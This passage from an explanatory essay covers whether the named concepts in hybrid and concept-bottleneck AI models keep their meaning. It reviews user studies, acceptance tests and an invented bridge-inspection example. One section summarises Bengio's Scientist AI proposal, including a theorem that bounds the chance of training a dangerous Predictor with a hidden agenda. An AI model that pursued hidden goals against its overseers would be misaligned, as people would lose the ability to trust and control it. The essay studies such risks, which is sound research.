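Visible concept errors may also make people reject a correct answer. In an exploratory analysis of birds the model classified correctly, each additional concept error multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.72 for people who could not edit the concepts, though the uncertainty was large (0.32 to 1.59). For people who could edit them, the figure was 1.21 in the results table and 1.12 in the text. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, so being able to fix a wrong concept may keep people from dismissing the whole prediction.

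### Doctors and card players

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested experts' corrections to a model's concepts. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each used the model to diagnose ten skin photographs. The model was right on 70% of those images, and participants could adjust each of its 22 concepts with a slider.

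Seven of the 12 doctors made changes to the model's concepts. They made 93 changes in all, only 14 of which changed the model's diagnosis. The doctors who made changes were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who made none. The changes generally maintained or improved the accuracy of the concepts, but the model's diagnoses did not improve. The researchers suggest that the model and the doctors weighted the concepts differently. With 12 participants and no group working without the model, the study can't show how much the model or its concepts helped.

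The final diagnosis matched the model's first answer on 65.6% of the images where a doctor changed a concept, and on 81.8% of the others. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that corrections brought the doctors' trust closer to the model's true accuracy. But the doctors may have changed concepts because they already disagreed with the model's diagnosis.

In the second experiment, 104 people, mostly university students and staff, played Blackjack with advice from a model. One version of the model chose the best move 98.9% of the time in testing, and the other 81.3%. Seeing concepts such as the total of the player's cards raised the players' accuracy from 84.6% to 91.0% with the better model, and from 78.1% to 81.4% with the worse one. The overall benefit was statistically significant on a one-tailed test. But a player who copied the better model would have been more accurate than every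 group.

Letting people correct the concepts had no significant effect on accuracy overall. With the worse model, players who made corrections scored 84.3%, and those who could have but didn't scored 75.7%. With the better model, players who made corrections scored 83.8%, and those who could have but didn't scored 86.6%. The groups had only 13 people each, but the pattern fits the arithmetic for the emails and birds, since corrections can help more when the extractor makes more mistakes.

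People may be better at correcting facts about themselves. Furby and colleagues describe an earlier system that recommended documents and let readers edit the concepts it used. Those edits made its recommendations 20% to 47% more accurate. Readers know their own interests well, whereas someone looking at an unfamiliar sparrow may be less reliable than the extractor.

### When the person is unsure

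Simulated experiments usually assume an expert who is always right and always certain. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) replaced that expert with judgements from 89 people recruited online. Each person described two bird photographs, covering 28 groups of attributes such as wing colour and tail shape. They could divide their confidence between options, for example 70% for a dagger-shaped beak and 30% for a pointed one. The researchers then fed the 4,984 sets of judgements into trained models as corrections. The participants never saw a model or its predictions, so the experiment tests the quality of their input but not how they would choose what to correct.

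Most people's confidence matched their accuracy fairly well, though a few were far off. On average, people underestimated small probabilities and overestimated large ones, often rounding them to 0% or 100%. The researchers judged accuracy by the usual attributes of each species, so some apparent mistakes may have been accurate descriptions of unusual photographs.

Some of the human judgements corrected a wrong prediction, and others made a correct prediction wrong. The models handled uncertain judgements poorly because they had been trained on yes-or-no concept labels. Training them on uncertain labels recovered some of the lost performance, but in simulations too much uncertainty in training made them perform worse.

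Simpler answer choices don't remove the problem. The people who labelled the bird dataset could mark an answer as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". To use "probably" as a correction, a developer has to turn it into a number, and Collins and colleagues found that the choice of number could dramatically change how accurately the model identified species. A radiologist who clicks "probably" on `bone spur` might mean 60% or 90%, and the model could give a different grade for each.

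### What the raters of Steerling's concepts saw

Guide Labs used people to check the names in Steerling's concept library, which a language model had written. For each concept, Madsen and colleagues gave raters a list of words that occur unusually often in passages labelled with it. They ranked the words by

lift = P(word | concept) / P(word)

If "ISBN" makes up 1 in 1,000 words in passages about publishing but 1 in 100,000 overall, its lift is 100. The raters did not see the passages.

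In the first phase, nine people read the word lists for 100 concepts, wrote their own names for the concepts and rated from 1 to 5 how well the words formed a recognisable concept. The average rating was 3.52. Of the 303 responses, 55% gave a score of 4 or 5, and 17% gave a 1 or 2. Agreement between raters was moderate, with an intraclass correlation of 0.43, which means that differences between concepts accounted for about 43% of the variation in scores. The raters all agreed on whether the words were coherent for 53% of the concepts.

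In the second phase, eight people rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 concepts, without knowing who or what had written them. The library's names averaged 3.98 and the human ones 3.50. Names borrowed from similar but different concepts scored 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers chose them, so the raters were not approving every plausible name. In direct comparisons, the library's name beat a human one with a probability of 0.62. However, the language model that wrote the library's names had seen 50 to 100 descriptive tags for each concept, while the human writers had only the word list.

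Madsen and colleagues note that their study tests the naming method, not every concept in the library, and that particular subjects and concepts still need their own audits. They also note that raters judged the names against words rather than the full source text, and that some word lists were noisy or needed specialist knowledge. The second phase covered about one in every 1,000 of the 33,732 labelled concepts.

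A more basic limit is that neither phase tested the trained model. The word lists came from labelled text and did not depend on Steerling. People's ratings of a concept's description show whether they understand its name, but not what the model's variable encodes.

Researchers could test a variable such as `publishing` by showing people new passages where it was high or low and asking whether each passage was about publishing. They would still need a separate test for leakage.

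### From six concepts to 160

When Ramaswamy and colleagues lengthened their explanations from 8 concepts to 32, the share of concepts that people recognised in each image fell from 71.7% to 56.8%. Most participants wanted no more than 32 concepts. One of the researchers' explanations described a bedroom as a weighted sum of 37 concepts, including `coffee-table` (weight −1.5) and `spotlight` (−0.1).

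Designers have responded by showing users less information. Bogani and colleagues used six concepts for this reason. *UFO* (2023), which describes a method for adjusting how understandable an explanation is, uses 16 in its main experiments and treats yes-or-no values as easier to reason with than probabilities.

But simplifying the values can hide part of the calculation. In the email and bird studies, the screen showed only whether each concept was detected, while the inference layer used each concept's exact strength. The instructions warned participants that the same set of detected concepts could lead to different answers. A person could therefore read the screen correctly and still be unable to predict the model's answer.

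Steerling's final configuration allows up to 160 concepts (32 labelled and 128 discovered) to contribute at each position in the text. That is five times the limit most of the participants preferred, and the set can change with each word. Guide Labs ranks concepts by how much they contribute to a passage, so users can start with the largest contributors. If all 160 contributed equally, the top ten would cover about 6% of the concepts' total contribution, but if a few dominated, the top ten might cover most of it. Developers could measure this share on ordinary text and show it beside the list, so users would know how much of the prediction the listed concepts accounted for.

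## How to design a system whose named parts keep their meaning

A team building a hybrid system first has to decide what the hand-written part will do, because that choice limits what training can change. It then has to make each named part correspond to the thing it is named after, and test whether it still does after training.

### Where to put the hand-written part

A checker gives the strongest guarantee, because training never changes the program that accepts or rejects the network's answers. *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude* (Linford, 2026) reports that volunteers took only a day to certify a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The team still has to make sure that the written rule means what they intend and that any sensor values it uses are accurate. The main drawback is that a checker needs an exact test for a good answer, which people can write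 for a proof or a braking distance but not for "this bridge looks dangerous".

Where no exact test exists, a team may still be able to write down how the data arise. It can then keep the whole model in code and use a network only to speed up inference. The written model defines the right answer, so the team can correct the network's guesses, as the importance weights did for the clinic program. The team still has to measure how often the network misses a cause entirely and how well the model describes the world. If it fits the model's numbers to data, it also has to check that the names still apply, because fitting caused `pneumonia` to include flu.

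A bottleneck suits tasks where people can list what matters but can't describe it pixel by pixel. Without a side channel, every prediction passes through named variables, but the design guarantees nothing else, so the team has to measure fit and purity. If the variables pass on only 0s and 1s and the two parts are trained independently, the inference layer can't learn to use extra information, which leaves mainly fit to check. The system loses accuracy whenever the concept list is incomplete. Gao and colleagues call this kind of loss an alignment tax, and on PartImageNet it exceeded 60 percentage points.

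Adding a residual beside the named parts recovers the lost accuracy but gives the weakest guarantee that those parts keep their meaning, because most residuals can take over what the named parts are supposed to compute. Kuang and Lin prove a stronger guarantee for residuals whose output is always orthogonal to the equation's. If the equation is correct, the best-fitting hybrid then has a residual of zero, so any sizeable residual is evidence against the equation. If the residual is also orthogonal to the effect of changing the equation's parameters, the team can fit the equation once and then fit the residual to what is left, with no further fitting. But the proofs apply only to inputs for which the orthogonality holds, and a network that can imitate any curve will not meet that condition. Most teams that add a residual will therefore have to measure how much it contributes to the prediction.

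It makes sense to take the first of these four positions that the task allows.

### How to tie the names to the world

Before paying for labels, the team can count the sets of meanings for the named parts that would give perfect answers, as with the 27 maps for the driving rule. If only the intended set would, correct answers may be enough to establish those meanings without labels.

Restricting the network is often the easiest way to reduce the number of maps, and in the driving example it cut them from 27 to 1. It works when the evidence for each concept is in a different place and something can locate it. The network also loses context, such as the pole that makes a small red patch easier to recognise as a traffic light.

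Another option is to train on a second task that uses the same concepts, as when DeepProbLog learned to recognize digits from their sums and products together. The team needs data for the second task, and a badly chosen task may remove few shortcuts, so it is worth recounting the shortcuts before collecting the data.

Labeling concepts is the most direct way to fix their meanings, but the labeling work grows quickly with the number of concept combinations. The count shows where labels are most useful. For example, if the only remaining doubt concerns images with both a pedestrian and a red light, annotators should start with those. The team should also keep some labels out of training for the tests below. Labels improve fit, but a concept's value can still carry other information.

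A penalty on the residual needs no labels, but it may lead to an estimate that is precise and wrong, as it did for the spring's stiffness. The penalty is safe only if the team knows something about what the equation leaves out.

### Six acceptance tests

| Test | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the hand-written part with nonsense and retrain | A network that doesn't need the written part | Wrong names on a part that the network does need |
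| Measure leakage | Extra information in a concept's value | Information that bypasses the concepts |
| Predict from the human-labelled parts alone | Dependence on residuals, unlabelled concepts and decimals | Wrong meanings that still give right answers |
| Correct named variables by hand | Outputs that don't change as the names imply | A misnamed variable that the rule uses consistently |
| Compare variables with measurements that training never used | Variables that match only the training signal | Variables that follow something correlated with the right quantity |
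| Test under changed conditions | Shortcuts that depend on gaps in the data | Failures in conditions that nobody tried |

In the nonsense test, a large drop in accuracy supports the original structure. A small drop means that the accuracy is not evidence for the structure, but it doesn't prove the structure wrong. Guthke and colleagues found that nonsensical constraints can even improve accuracy.

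### An invented example

Suppose a highway agency wants to know which bridges an engineer must visit within a month. Its team trains a model on photographs that inspectors have labelled with ten defects, such as `rust` and `crack`. The model's extractor turns each photograph into a probability for each defect and 16 unnamed numbers, and a small network uses these to make the decision. The team tests the model on 2,000 photographs, half of which call for a visit. It gets 92% of decisions and 95% of defects right.

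The team also trains a plain version. It has 14 defects, passes on only 0s and 1s, has no unnamed numbers, and uses independent training.

| Result | First version | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% | 87% |
| Accuracy after retraining with shuffled defect labels | 89% | 50% |
| Accuracy with the unnamed numbers held at their averages | 78% | 87% |
| Accuracy with the defect values also rounded to 0 or 1 | 70% | 87% |
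| Decisions that corrected defects put right / made wrong | 20 / 50 | 50 / 30 |
| Correlation of `rust` with rust depth in drilled samples | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy on photographs taken in rain | 85% | 76% |

The first version scores 42 points above the 50% expected from guessing. The unnamed numbers account for 14 of those points and the decimals for another 8. The remaining 20, or 48% of the total, come from the labelled defects as yes-or-no facts. That 48% is the figure to report for the share of the prediction that passes through human-labelled parts. It is approximate, because the decision network never saw averaged or rounded values in training and may handle them badly. As a check, the team can train a new classifier on the inspectors' own labels. If it scores about 71%, then 70% is a fair estimate of the accuracy possible with ten yes-or-no defects.

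Shuffling the labels lowered the first version's score by only 3 points. A network with unnamed numbers can evidently learn the task almost as well without identifying the defects, even though this model relied on them for about half of its advantage. Corrections fixed 20 decisions but made 50 others wrong, raising the number of errors from 160 to 190.

The first version's `rust` has a correlation of 0.55 with rust depth, but the team finds that a bridge's age alone gives 0.54, so `rust` may mostly be detecting old bridges.

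The plain version does well on all of these tests, though it makes 100 more wrong decisions in 2,000, but it fails in the rain. The names help here because all the information passes through 14 values that an inspector can check. The team finds `damp_stain` switched on in 60% of the rainy photographs, while inspectors marked it in 15%. The team can then add labelled pictures of wet concrete and test again. The first version lost fewer points in the rain, but if one of its unnamed numbers caused the loss, nobody would know what kind of pictures to add.

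A single training run can mislead, so the team should repeat the comparison from several random starts. Even for one fixed model, a score of 92% on 2,000 photographs is uncertain by about 1.2 points either way.

### Why the tests have to be repeated at each scale

Suppose the agency retrains the first version with a network ten times larger and adds 500,000 photographs labeled with decisions but not defects. Accuracy will probably rise, but the old test results no longer apply. The larger extractor can fit more information into the same ten probabilities. Training on the new photographs also rewards any defect values that give the right decision, even if those values are wrong, so the defect scores may fall, as DeepProbLog's concept score did on dashcam images.

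Tests on small models can't establish whether a larger model's named parts will keep their meaning, since such tests did not predict the late rise in Steerling-8B's independence loss. Instruction tuning raised that loss again, so a team should test after each stage of training as well as at each model size.

The nonsense test requires a second full training run, so a team can run it at several smaller sizes and look for a trend. If shuffling the labels lowers the score by 20 points in a small model, 9 in a medium one and 4 in a larger one, the names are becoming less necessary as the network grows. The other five tests need only the finished model, some new data and perhaps a small extra classifier, so the team can run them at full size.

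### Does readability have to cost accuracy?

The invented agency gave up five points of accuracy so that it could trust the names of its system's parts. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that such a loss is always necessary. In her work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms she compared differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped her team correct the data and discard false assumptions, and the most accurate models they found were short and readable.

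Her other main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. A three-rule model that uses only age and past crimes is equally accurate. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and if people mistype each input 1% of the time, about 73% of forms will contain an error.

Rudin also objects to explaining a black box after training it. An explanation that matched the model completely would be the model itself, so any simpler one must be wrong somewhere. Madsen and colleagues add that even a faithful explanation of this kind can be arbitrary.

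*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares a black box with a readable model that adds up one curve per input, and with a predictor built only from explanations of the black box. On a ranking score where chance is 0.5, the black box got 0.917, the readable model 0.900 and the explanation-based predictor 0.895. A user could therefore keep the black box's accuracy and still get explanations that carry nearly as much information as the readable model. But the method doesn't test whether a person would understand the explanations, and an unfaithful explanation could also score well. The result also partly supports Rudin, since the readable model scored only 0.017 below the black box. *Improving Explanations* (2026) describes the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as still contentious, with the lack of an objective measure of interpretability as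 part of the dispute.

The more important limit for hybrids, which Rudin acknowledges, is that her claim is strongest for structured data whose features already mean something. For example, `age` means a defendant's age because someone copied it from a record. In the bridge model, a network produces `rust`, so the name is an explanation of a black box, and her objection to such explanations applies to it. She thinks some kinds of interpretability can be built into image models without loss of accuracy. The results for hard bottlenecks fit that view on birds but not on PartImageNet. Where reliable records exist, a team should use them instead of an extractor.

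### Knowledge bases and theories written as sentences

Cyc is a database of millions of common-sense facts that people have been writing by hand since 1984. In *Let's buy out Cyc for use in AGI interpretability systems* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed paying Cyc's owner to make it public, though he didn't think Cyc would lead to advanced AI. He wanted researchers to link the parts of a trained network to Cyc's symbols, then check whether the network agreed with Cyc's facts, such as that air can pass through a screen door. Disagreement in one area would suggest that some links there were wrong. Unlike ordinary language, Cyc also has a separate symbol for each meaning of a word.

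A commenter replied that language models can already produce such knowledge, and that researchers would achieve more by spending the likely cost, which he put at $25 million, on those models. Byrnes said he would welcome a readable knowledge base from any source, but he didn't see how an automatic one would get unambiguous labels. In January 2026 he marked the post as badly outdated. Raters preferred the machine-written names in Steerling's concept library to human ones, which suggests that labels are now less of an obstacle, though people checked only a small sample.

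Agreement with facts has another weakness as a test, because facts connect symbols only to other symbols, as in Harnad's Chinese dictionary. If Cyc held the same facts about two species of sparrow, a researcher could swap the two symbols' links and every fact would still hold. Adding facts reduces the number of possible swaps, so a large knowledge base would make a good seventh acceptance test, but someone would still have to check the links against real sparrows.

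Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI would use sentences as its variables. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes combining a world model that generates theories as readable statements with a neural network that estimates how probable an answer is, given those theories. This resembles using a network only for inference, except that a machine also writes the theories.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the latest version. Its core is a network called the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build the system, gives an example in *The Case for Scientist AI*, where the Predictor returns a probability of 0.05 that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. Before training, a step called contextualization separates facts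 from claims. A measured temperature enters the data as a fact, but a forecast enters only as a record that a certain person made it. The forecast's truth becomes a hidden variable for the Predictor to estimate.

The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a Predictor that is dangerous even behind a filter that withholds risky answers:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

The theorem sorts all possible Predictors into groups with similar training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and C to be small because training never rewards the Predictor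 for the effects of its answers. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes this as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. The theorem doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes.

It also doesn't settle whether a hidden variable represents the statement it is named after. Suppose many websites repeat a false claim X. A variable named "X is true" could help predict those pages by tracking whether people believe X. Bengio and colleagues reply that a real fact explains evidence from many sources, so training should favour it. They also expect meanings learned from measured facts to carry over to hidden ones, because the same language describes both. But they treat these expectations as assumptions for others to validate, and accept that a statement's wording doesn't fix its meaning by itself.

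Researchers could check this with the fifth acceptance test by withholding a set of measurements, training the Predictor on what people had said about them, and seeing whether its probabilities followed the measurements or the opinions. They would first need a working system, and the paper specifies contextualization only as a list of requirements. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026 that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

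### Does computation make hand-written knowledge pointless?

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that building human knowledge into AI systems tends to fail. In 70 years of AI research, he finds that built-in knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off, and methods based on search and learning overtake those based on human knowledge as computing gets cheaper. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

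Some evidence on hybrids supports him, such as the LSTM's narrow lead over the river hybrids. But his argument is about performance, and an agency that has to justify closing a bridge may reasonably accept a lower score in exchange for an explanation it can check. Competition could still make the named parts lose their meaning, because a team that is losing to a more accurate rival will be tempted to add a residual and later enlarge it.

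The best answer to Sutton is to hand-write only the parts that don't compete with learning. A proof checker, for example, leaves the whole search to the network. Sutton notes that modern vision networks keep a few built-in ideas, such as convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image. Convolution limits how the network computes, but the network still learns its own features. Similarly, an extractor that sees only the area around the traffic light still has to learn what a red light looks like. A hand-written list of bird attributes, by contrast, replaces features the network could have learned itself, and the resulting loss of accuracy may grow as networks get better at learning features.
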